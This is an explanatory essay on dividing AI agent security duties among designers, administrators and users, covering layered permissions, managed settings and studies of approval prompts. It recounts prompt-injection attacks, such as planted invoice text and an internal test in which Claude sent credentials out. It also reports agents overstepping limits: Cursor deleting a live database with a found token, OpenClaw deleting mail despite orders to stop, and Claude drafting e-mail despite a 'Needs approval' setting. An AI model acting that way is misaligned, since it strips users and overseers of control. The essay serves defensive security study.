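# Who should be responsible for the security of AI agents: designers and administrators, or end users

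## AI agents, their security rules and four kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal and carries them out with software tools. People use agents to write programs, sort mail, fill in forms and pay bills. An agent can also do these things wrongly, or do them for an outsider, so somebody has to decide what each agent may do. That could be the company that builds the agent, the staff who run it for an employer, or the person who gives it its tasks. Security researchers, governments and the companies that build agents disagree about how to divide this responsibility.

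The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working definition is a system that uses outside tools to pursue goals for a user. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools.

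A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as "send e-mail" with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result as text to the model, which then writes its next request. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates this cycle with a Claude-based agent that files travel expenses. The agent transcribes a photo of each receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill because it exceeds a nightly cap, the agent reads the rejection and may ask whether it should look up the company's expense rules before trying again. The agent takes this step without a script, whereas a fixed program would have stopped at the error.

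Suppose an office worker has an agent that reads her mail, files her expense claims and pays small bills from a company account. It can also open a shared drive because her department keeps its invoices there, and the same drive holds the customer list. After working well for months, the agent sends the customer list to a stranger.

### Three sources of harm

The list could have gone out for quite different reasons. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

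Perhaps the worker caused it herself, by telling the agent to send the list to "Chris" without saying which one. The Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed real addresses through a similar slip, though it involved AI-written code and no agent. The Straits Times reported in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* that an employee asked an AI tool for a program to send a mass e-mail but did not ask it to hide the recipients from one another. The program sent the message in batches of 1,000 and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses to others. Singapore's data protection commission found human error and concluded that the tool had not malfunctioned.

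A user can also mean harm. Six national cyber security agencies give a hypothetical example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An employee tells a software-update agent to install a patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no right to touch those logs, but the agent has broad write access and deletes them.

The model may go wrong even when nobody misuses or attacks it. It can make a plain mistake, such as misreading an address. It can also overreach by taking an action beyond the user's task, whether or not an attacker caused it. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, suffered a severe case in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, whose account The Indian Express reported in *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the coding agent Cursor ran into mismatched credentials during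 a routine job, found an access token elsewhere in the system, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that rental firms lost reservations, and some could find no record of people arriving to pick up a car.

More capable models still carry this risk. Anthropic observes that they make fewer obvious errors but are also better at reaching a goal by means that nobody thought to forbid. The company has seen its own models break out of a closed environment to finish a task.

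Outside attackers typically use prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. In the worker's case, this might be an invoice from an unknown sender, with a line in white text telling the agent to reply with the current customer list. The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. Security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own attempts to keep the two apart. That is a conjecture, and training does help, but anyone who can write to the worker once can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

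The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum uses as a test what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The worker's agent has all three. If it had lacked any one of them, the stranger could not have used the invoice to get the list. But removing one also makes an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can write only to approved addresses is little help with new customers.

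An incident can have more than one source. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing an attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt. A step buried in the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker wrote the instruction, but a trusting user delivered it, so Claude had no sign that anything was wrong.

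### Policies and the software that enforces them

Anthropic concluded from the exercise that only a limit outside the model that blocked the upload no matter who asked for it would have worked. Such a limit consists of a rule and something that applies it.

A security policy is the set of rules for which actions an agent may take, on what, and when. The worker's company might let the agent read any message and pay bills up to a fixed sum, but forbid it to attach anything from the customer folder to mail sent outside the company. An enforcement point is the software outside the model that checks each action against the policy before the action runs. For mail, it could sit in the gateway that every outgoing message passes through.

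*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. An authorised user, an administrator or an application developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads during a task may expand the permissions it grants. Together, the enforcement points must catch every action that affects security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can later exploit an "allow" decision that is out of date.

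An agent's security can fail because a rule is wrong or because the software checks a sound rule badly. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, once asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let the network command "ping" run freely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how a planted instruction used "ping" to send out secret keys inside an address lookup. The software had applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. In three other flaws, which outsiders reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026, the rule was sound but the check came too late. In the clearest case, Claude Code ran commands from a downloaded project's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the folder.

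An instruction typed to the model is just more text in its context, not an enforced policy or a check, and it can get lost. Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. By her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting mail and continued despite her repeated typed orders to stop, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records. A mail connection that lacked the power to delete, or that held each deletion until she clicked to approve it, would not have depended on the instruction remaining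 in the model's context.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code. The software, not the model, enforces permission rules. A user's prompts and instruction files shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what the software allows. Anthropic describes instruction files as ["context, not enforced configuration"](#), though it also finds that Claude follows specific and concise instructions more consistently.

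 Anthropic points anyone who needs an action blocked regardless of what the model decides to a check that runs before the tool does.

Typed rules are common all the same. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists four policy layers in commercial products where end users write constraints in free text, and none in the 13 research papers it covers. Crane, after losing his database, put the objection bluntly: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is the block of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's own.)

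Even an enforced rule covers only what the enforcement point can recognise. In Claude Code, for example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, misses the same command with an option inserted after "git". Anthropic warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program. For limits that must hold, it recommends a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. These restrictions apply however a command is worded, and a password kept outside the sandbox cannot leak from it.

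Sandboxes are coarse, however. A sandbox can keep the customer folder out of the agent's reach altogether, but if the worker wants help answering customers, the agent needs access to that folder. The sandbox does not then distinguish a customer from a stranger.

### The parties

Four parties can shape what the worker's agent does. The model provider trains the language model inside it. The designer builds the agent product and sets its built-in limits and its defaults, which apply unless someone with the right to change them does so. The provider and designer were separate companies at PocketOS, where Cursor ran on Anthropic's model, but Anthropic fills both roles for Claude Code. The administrator, a person or team, configures and governs agents for an organisation. The end user gives the agent its tasks, at work or at home. Some frameworks for dividing duties count more parties, such as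 tool suppliers.

A home user has no administrator. With Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, administrators at enterprise customers can fix in advance which folders the agent may open, whereas a person at home picks the folder herself, subject only to the designer's limits. If the office worker used the same agent for her household bills, either those limits or her own choices would have to replace the administrator's rules.

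### Four kinds of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for the lost customer list runs several questions together.

Setting the rule means deciding in advance what the agent may do. For example, the worker's administrator had allowed the agent to write to any outside address. Deciding the single case means allowing or blocking one particular action. The user often does this through a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one action while the agent is working. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of these prompts. Software that applies a rule can also decide the case, as can a second model that reviews the first one's actions.

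Answering afterwards means explaining what went wrong to people entitled to an explanation, such as customers or a regulator, and putting it right. This can be hard even for an organisation that tries to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment that goes wrong after several agents have each handled part of it. The logs are fragmented, and there is no clear way to tell which component or design choice was at fault.

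Bearing the loss means ending up with the harm, whether that is lost money, lost time or exposure to fraud. The law may shift the loss from the person who first suffered it to someone else. Liability is the legal duty to bear or repay a loss, and a person can suffer a loss without being liable for it.

These responsibilities fell on four parties in a break-in at the web hosting company Vercel in April 2026. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), Context AI had offered an office product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this. An intruder at Context AI then probably stole some users' access tokens, and used one to enter Vercel's workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker reached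 internal systems from there and read credentials that customers had stored with the company.

Whoever administered Vercel's workspace had set the rule, and the employee decided the single case. Vercel answered for the incident by publishing a running bulletin, notifying the affected customers and closing the incident on 16 October. Customers bore a loss because they had to replace the exposed credentials. The detail about Vercel's settings comes from Context AI, which had lost the tokens and had reason to shift the blame. The damage came through access that a person had granted to an agent product, and it involved no model misbehavior or prompt injection.

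### Three positions

The central position is that designers and administrators should set the rules and users should work within them. Anthropic takes this view where approving an exception requires expertise that the typical user lacks. In those cases, it wants administrators to set a boundary that is "absolute and always-on".

On the user-based position, the person whose mail, money and records the agent handles should set the rules. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) call for user-level rules in addition to product-wide ones. They give the example of a rule that lets an agent share passport details only with recognised airlines. This rule suits neither a traveller who books through a specialist service nor one who never wants the details shared.

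Under the layered position, designers and administrators should set the outer limits, and users should make their own choices within them. The Frontier Model Forum leans toward this position. It describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers and users, who each control different parts of the system.

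## How security rules are divided between designers, administrators and users

Under the layered position, someone has to decide who writes each rule and who may change it. Operating system designers faced the same problem when many people began to share one computer. Security engineers still use the US military's terms for the solutions.

### Mandatory and discretionary control

The US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. The Orange Book graded computer systems by how well they protected secrets, and it distinguished two kinds of access control. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it, and people with access can often pass it on. Under mandatory access control, every file has a label such as "secret", every person has a clearance, and the system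 compares the two, so even a file's owner cannot show a secret file to an uncleared colleague.

Engineers now use "mandatory" more broadly, for any rule that the people working under it cannot change. SELinux, an extension of the Linux operating system, applies such rules to programs. An administrator can use it to block a web server from reading private folders even when the server's account has permission to read them.

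Discretionary control has an old weakness that matters a great deal for agents. A program normally runs with the rights of the person who started it, including the right to share, so a malicious program can give away whatever that person could. The office worker's agent also runs with her rights, so if she may mail the customer list to anyone, the agent may too, and a stranger can exploit this by planting an instruction in an invoice. A mandatory rule on the customer folder prevents the agent, the stranger and the worker from sending the list, even when the worker has a good reason to.

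Whether a rule is mandatory depends on who can change it, not on who wrote it or how strictly software applies it. Software can enforce a user's own prohibition as strictly as an administrator's, and an administrator can write a default that anyone may switch off.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, adds two principles. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the rights its job requires. Fail-safe defaults mean that access is denied unless someone has granted it, so mistakes in granting access tend to be noticed. If an administrator forgets to add a new customer to a list of permitted addresses, the agent won't email the customer and somebody complains. If the system instead blocks only listed addresses and she leaves a stranger off the list, the agent can email the stranger and perhaps nobody notices.

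Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. No administrator could have set that limit beforehand, because nobody knew about the task until the user typed it.

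If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent's rights should change again. Software could wipe the agent's memory and work out a new policy from the new request, which is safe but loses useful context. If it keeps the memory, it has to work out the new policy while the memory may contain text written by an outsider. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

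### Product-level and user-level policy

For agents, Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level policies, which are the same for everyone who uses an agent product, from user-level policies, which can differ from person to person. These terms do not exactly match the older ones. A designer can ship a product-level rule as a default that users may change, and an administrator's rules for one company fall somewhere between the two levels.

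Much of the research on secure agents provides only product-level rules. Michael and Roesner looked for work that lets rules vary by user, and from 30 candidates they kept 21 systems and proposals from 2024 to 2026. Their taxonomy has three steps for handling a user's wish, which they call specifying, deriving and enforcing.

Suppose the office worker wants no customer data to leave the company. Six of the 21 systems let her write that rule in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Another five predict the rules from her request or its context, so she doesn't have to specify any. The rest use security labels, structured rules or program code.

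The system then has to derive details that software can check, such as which folder holds customer data and which addresses count as outside. Nine systems can use the user's entry unchanged. Others have an AI model translate it or guess at a rule the user never stated. Finally, the system has to enforce the result. Twelve systems can check actions with ordinary software, and most of the others rely on an AI model somewhere in the check. Later steps don't correct earlier mistakes, so if a model translates "customer data" into the wrong folder, even flawless software will guard the wrong folder.

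Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in this work: little effort for the user, rules with a formal definition, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Each aim appears in about half of the 21 systems, but no system achieves all three. The researchers think one could, since several proposals already combine two. Only six systems clearly let a user change or withdraw a rule after setting it, a gap that matters more to someone who uses an agent every day.

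They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They used fresh accounts and granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They gave the agents tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permissions and tried the tasks again.

The products tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Codex users could hand approvals to an automatic reviewer, a language model that decides for them. This option was off by default and clearly marked, but it applied to either every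 tool in the session or none.

Claude's behaviour was the most troubling, because the setting did not work as labelled. With e-mail drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log listed the action as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could not turn off the automatic decision except by blocking the tool entirely, although an unsent draft does little harm and a user who asks for one presumably wants it. Claude Cowork had a related fault. It offered no way to withdraw access to a folder, and an old session kept its access when someone reopened it.

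The survey covers only five closed products from two companies, and any of them may have changed since. Still, it shows that users currently lack much of what they would need to take responsibility for security. They can answer repeated questions or let a model they cannot inspect answer for them, but they have few good ways to state their own rules once and have software follow them.

### The layered scheme

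The layered position can be written as a formula. For a task *t*, let D be the set of actions that the designer permits, A the set that the administrator permits, U the set that the user permits, and N(*t*) the set that the task needs. The agent may then do only what lies in all four:

P(*t*) = D ∩ A ∩ U ∩ N(*t*)

Each party can remove actions from the result, and none can put back what another has removed. For a home user, A drops out.

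Real rules also need a middle answer, "ask", between "allow" and "never". The rule in force for an action is the strictest of the designer's locked limit, the administrator's locked limit and the user's choice. If the user has made no choice, the default is used instead. The user can tighten a locked limit but not loosen it. Whether she tightens a locked limit or replaces a default, her choice is a standing rule, which applies to every later action of that kind.

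The table applies the scheme to the office worker's agent. Where the worker is free to choose, the agent has no access until she makes a choice, following the principle of safe defaults.

| Action | Rule from above | Status | Worker's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's own permissions | Never | Locked by designer | Allow | Blocked |
| Attach a file from the customer folder to outside mail | Never | Locked by administrator | Allow | Blocked |
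| Pay a bill above the company's fixed sum | Ask | Locked by administrator | Allow | Agent asks |
| Pay a bill up to that sum | Allow | Administrator's default | Ask | Agent asks |
| Write to an outside address | Ask | Designer's default | Allow for three regular suppliers | Agent writes to those three and asks about others |
| Read her folder of personal mail | None | Free | Never | Blocked |

All these results assume that the task needs the action. If the worker asks only for a summary of this month's invoices, the agent should not make payments or send messages, even if the other rules allow it. When her agent sent the customer list to a stranger, no rule from the designer, the administrator or the worker prohibited it. The action was ruled out only because her task didn't need it, and no software checked whether the agent's actions fit the task.

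The task term is the hardest to define because nobody writes it out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. Even if the rules allow the supplier and the amount, renewal is outside the task because it commits the company to a contract. A payment limit cannot prevent this because it restricts only the amount.

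Suppose an outside auditor needs the customer list by Friday. The worker asks her agent to send it, but the lock on the customer folder blocks the message. She cannot lift the lock, so she asks the administrator, who confirms the auditor's address and allows this one file to be sent only to that address until Friday. The formula still holds, because it was the administrator, not the worker, who enlarged the administrator's set. But the administrator, who normally sets rules, is now deciding a single case.

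OpenAI recommends much the same procedure. When a legitimate task requires something the agent's limits forbid, the agent should pause while someone with authority decides whether to allow it, preferably temporarily. The people running the agent should be able to see which limit blocked it and what evidence would justify an exception. OpenAI also warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools. If the administrator takes until Monday to decide, the worker may well attach the list to a message from her own mail program. A home user blocked by a rule the designer has locked has no administrator to ask, and can only give up the task, do it by hand or change products.

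### What administrators can lock in current products

Claude Code comes close to this scheme, with some differences. An administrator can deploy "managed settings" to every machine in an organisation. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, these take precedence over the settings in a user's or project's own files. A user who wants a locked value changed has to ask the administrator.

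When settings conflict, the highest-ranking one applies even if it is not the strictest, so an administrator's looser setting generally overrides a user's stricter one. Anthropic makes exceptions for a few security settings, where a stricter lower-ranking value still applies. Some managed values only set defaults. For example, an administrator who names a language model sets the one users start with, and needs a separate list of permitted models to limit their choice.

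Permission rules combine differently. Claude Code pools the rules from all levels and checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", stopping at the first match. An administrator's "deny" or "ask" therefore overrides a user's "allow", as the formula requires. But an administrator's list of allowed actions does not limit users to those actions, because they can add their own. To prevent this, the administrator can turn on a setting that makes only managed permission rules count. According to Anthropic's documentation, this excludes users' "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules alike. The worker could then no longer loosen the company's rules, but she would also lose the "never" on her personal mail.

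Users often create standing rules by answering permission prompts. When a programmer approves a command and picks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an "allow" rule for that project. She can list her rules and remove one while the agent is working, and the change takes effect from the agent's next tool call.

Administrators' rules can also override one another. An organisation can deliver managed settings through Anthropic's web console, its own device-management system or a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others, without warning. A security team's strict file could lose its effect when a colleague sets one unrelated option in the console. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead, and then the strictest value of each lock generally applies.

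An administrator's rules may not apply everywhere an agent works. Claude Cowork runs on Claude Code, but it never fetches the policy that an administrator has set for Claude Code in the web console. On a user's own machine, it reads the policy stored on the device by default, but sessions on Anthropic's remote machines have no device policy to read. An administrator's rules can also block too much. If an administrator allows only managed permission rules, Cowork loses the rules that let it save files in the folder a user has connected. In a session that asks before edits, it also cannot show the prompt, so Claude reports each save as blocked until the administrator adds a rule for that folder.

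Other companies offer similar controls. OpenAI's documentation for Codex separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a policy file for its coding agent that only someone with administrator rights can edit. The agent's desktop version reads the file's account restrictions but does not enforce them.

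Any such lock depends on the administrator's control of the machine. Anthropic notes that a developer with administrator rights on her own computer can edit the managed file, and that managed settings do not apply to other tools. A mistyped rule can also undo a policy. If an administrator garbles the whole list of permitted outside tool servers, Claude Code follows the principle of safe defaults and permits none until someone repairs the list. But it ignores a garbled minimum version number, so that a bad update cannot stop the program from starting across the company.

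### Rules in the software and rules in the model

Model providers also set an order of authority for the model to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which the company uses in training, generally gives operators more trust than users. Operators are businesses that build products on the model, so an agent's designer is usually an operator, as is an employer that builds its own agent. An operator may, within Anthropic's limits, narrow or widen what users can ask for, but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, likewise ranks OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. It gives text returned by a tool, such as a web page, no authority by default.

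These rankings resemble the layered scheme, but they hold only as far as the model follows them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers train the model on examples until it puts system instructions first, then the user's instructions, then tool output. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that such training gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the input.

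The controls that administrators use also differ in how much they depend on a model. In Claude Code, an administrator can distribute an instruction file that users can neither edit nor exclude, but its effect still depends on the model, unlike that of a permission rule or a sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode falls in between. A second model decides which actions go ahead, guided by plain prose rules such as "Never run terraform apply" (a command that changes live cloud systems). Administrators can forbid auto mode. OpenAI advises companies that a reviewing model may flag doubtful cases but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

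A rule set by a designer or administrator can be weak, and a user's rule can be strong if software enforces it. But Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian find in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that the firmest controls usually require a programmer's skills or an administrator's rights, while rules that end users write mostly rely on the model to obey them. Their data include exceptions from two coding agents. End users can set Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission options in GitHub's Copilot CLI, and software enforces both.

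### How common each control is

Wang, Li and Tian examined the public documentation of 21 agent systems in commercial or general use, up to April 2026. They sorted the controls that involve a person into five categories.

| Control | Systems that have it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Scope settings: which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 16 |
| Runtime approval: a person allows or denies an action as it comes up | 15 |
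| Written policy: rules that say what the agent may do | 14 |
| Trust labels: a person marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 |
| Intent anchoring: software checks each action against the user's original request | 0 |

Many systems combine several of these controls. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each have all three common ones. The counts record only that a control exists, not how many customers turn it on. A written policy counts the same whether software enforces it or it is only a paragraph that the model may stop following.

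The zero for intent anchoring is hard to reconcile with what Michael and Roesner saw only weeks later, when Claude approved its own e-mail draft because it had inferred permission from the request. Classification explains part of the difference. Wang, Li and Tian define intent anchoring as using the user's ordinary request as the standard and requiring nothing more from the user. They put models that judge actions against written rules under written policy, including the reviewing model in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. Claude Code's auto mode, which has prose rules, would fit there at least in part.

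Claude's draft does look like intent anchoring, and the kind of evidence probably matters most in this case. Wang, Li and Tian worked from public documents and acknowledge that products may contain mechanisms their makers have not disclosed. Michael and Roesner found this mechanism by reading a browser log. They also tested later, so some of what they saw may have been new.

The zero therefore means that no vendor in the sample had publicly documented a control of that exact type by April 2026, not that products leave these decisions to people. Wang, Li and Tian also write that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Claude Code's auto mode is a counterexample, because a model decides the approvals. They also cite the zero as evidence that agents need human judgment of intent, but it is weak evidence for that.

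## Whether users can judge the actions they are asked to approve

Most agent products ask the user to approve at least some actions while the agent works. The first argument for central control is that these approvals are unreliable. If they were reliable, end users could take on much of the responsibility for security, because nothing harmful would run without their consent. But an approval protects the user only if she reads the request, understands what the action would do, and is free to refuse it. Often at least one of these conditions is not met, so the system's security cannot depend on approval alone, and designers or administrators must set limits that hold whatever the user clicks.

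The premises are fairly sound, but the conclusion is weaker, because a user who answers approval prompts badly might still set good limits of her own in advance.

### Reading the request

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%. But when Claude presented a plan for a piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as a clumsy design, but the gap suggests that they think about some requests and approve others with little thought.

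Practitioners' accounts of their own behaviour are somewhat more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true figure is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

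Other users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The agent had done confirmed harm in 158 of them, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both).

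Poor user review was still the least common of the three causes that Zhong and colleagues counted. Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software to 218. These reports can't show how often approval works, because a user who refuses a bad deletion has no damage to report. But they do show that many users who face a stream of prompts stop reviewing them. According to Zhong and colleagues, these users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

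### Understanding what the action would do

In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions listed on screen before they installed an app. An agent's requests are harder to judge than an app's fixed list, because the agent writes new commands as it works. Salerno and colleagues point out that the user has to work out both what a command would do and whether it fits the task she delegated.

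Sometimes even an expert could not tell from the prompt whether an action is safe. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues describe a project that depends on a malicious package. When the agent builds the project, the package's script reads the user's private login key and changes her settings, but the prompt would show only an ordinary build command. A user who approves it has not been careless, because the prompt lacked the information she needed to judge it.

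People may also overestimate what they understand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood what their agents did. But almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. Several understood an agent's output but not how it chose its actions or used their data. One approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

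### Being able to refuse

A user can always click "deny", but then the work may stop. One interviewee said of reviewing requests when a delivery is due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought in the rush to finish. Under this kind of pressure, even a user who understands a request may approve it, so clearer wording would not help her much.

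Refusing a request may also fail to prevent what the user meant to forbid. A practitioner debugging with Codex refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to. But a "deny" button does not show whether the user means "do not read my password file" or "do not do anything that needs my password".

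Habit creates a further problem for products that learn from past answers. If a user has approved the same kind of request fifty times, the software might treat her approvals as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, because she may only have been tired or in a hurry.

### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

The telemetry is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show whether the requests users refused were the harmful ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user approves 930, her 70 refusals may include all 10 harmful requests or none of them.

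Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful requests that the user approves, and *b* the share of harmless requests that she approves. Her overall approval rate is then

*hm* + (1 − *h*)*b*

If 1% of requests are harmful (*h*) and users approve 93% of all requests, a reviewer who catches every harmful request (*m* = 0) approves 93.9% of harmless ones, and a reviewer who catches none (*m* = 1) approves 92.9%. An analyst cannot use telemetry to tell the two apart without knowing which requests were harmful. A high approval rate is expected if agents mostly ask to do reasonable things, and Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

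To find *m*, somebody has to label a sample of requests as harmful or harmless without seeing the user's answers, and then compare the labels with those answers. Harmful requests are rare, so the sample would need to be large. People also disagree about the labels. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a fair number of actions, there may be no agreed label to compare the user's answer with.

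Experimenters can avoid both difficulties by planting clearly harmful requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the time, and fatigue lowered this to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

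The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review. Users did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those asked to approve or reject each action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%). But their only task was to supervise the agent, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered a single dangerous command while doing other work, which is closer to how most people use an agent.

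If reviewers like these saw the ten harmful requests in the example, they would approve about four at the second experiment's rate and almost nine at Anthropic's. So the objection is right about the 93%, but even in the better data, approval fails too often to be a reliable safeguard.

### How much a better prompt helps

Some of these errors come from poor approval prompts, which designers could improve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much improving them would help. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The prompt looks harmless because the recipient is right and the file name is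 unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for a total of 960.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
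|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt showed the original instruction at the top and described the pending action in one place, including where the attachment came from (raw invoice rows, for example). Users had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the instruction, but they could open the recorded events that the description was based on.

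Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each prompt, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, users approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with both prompts.

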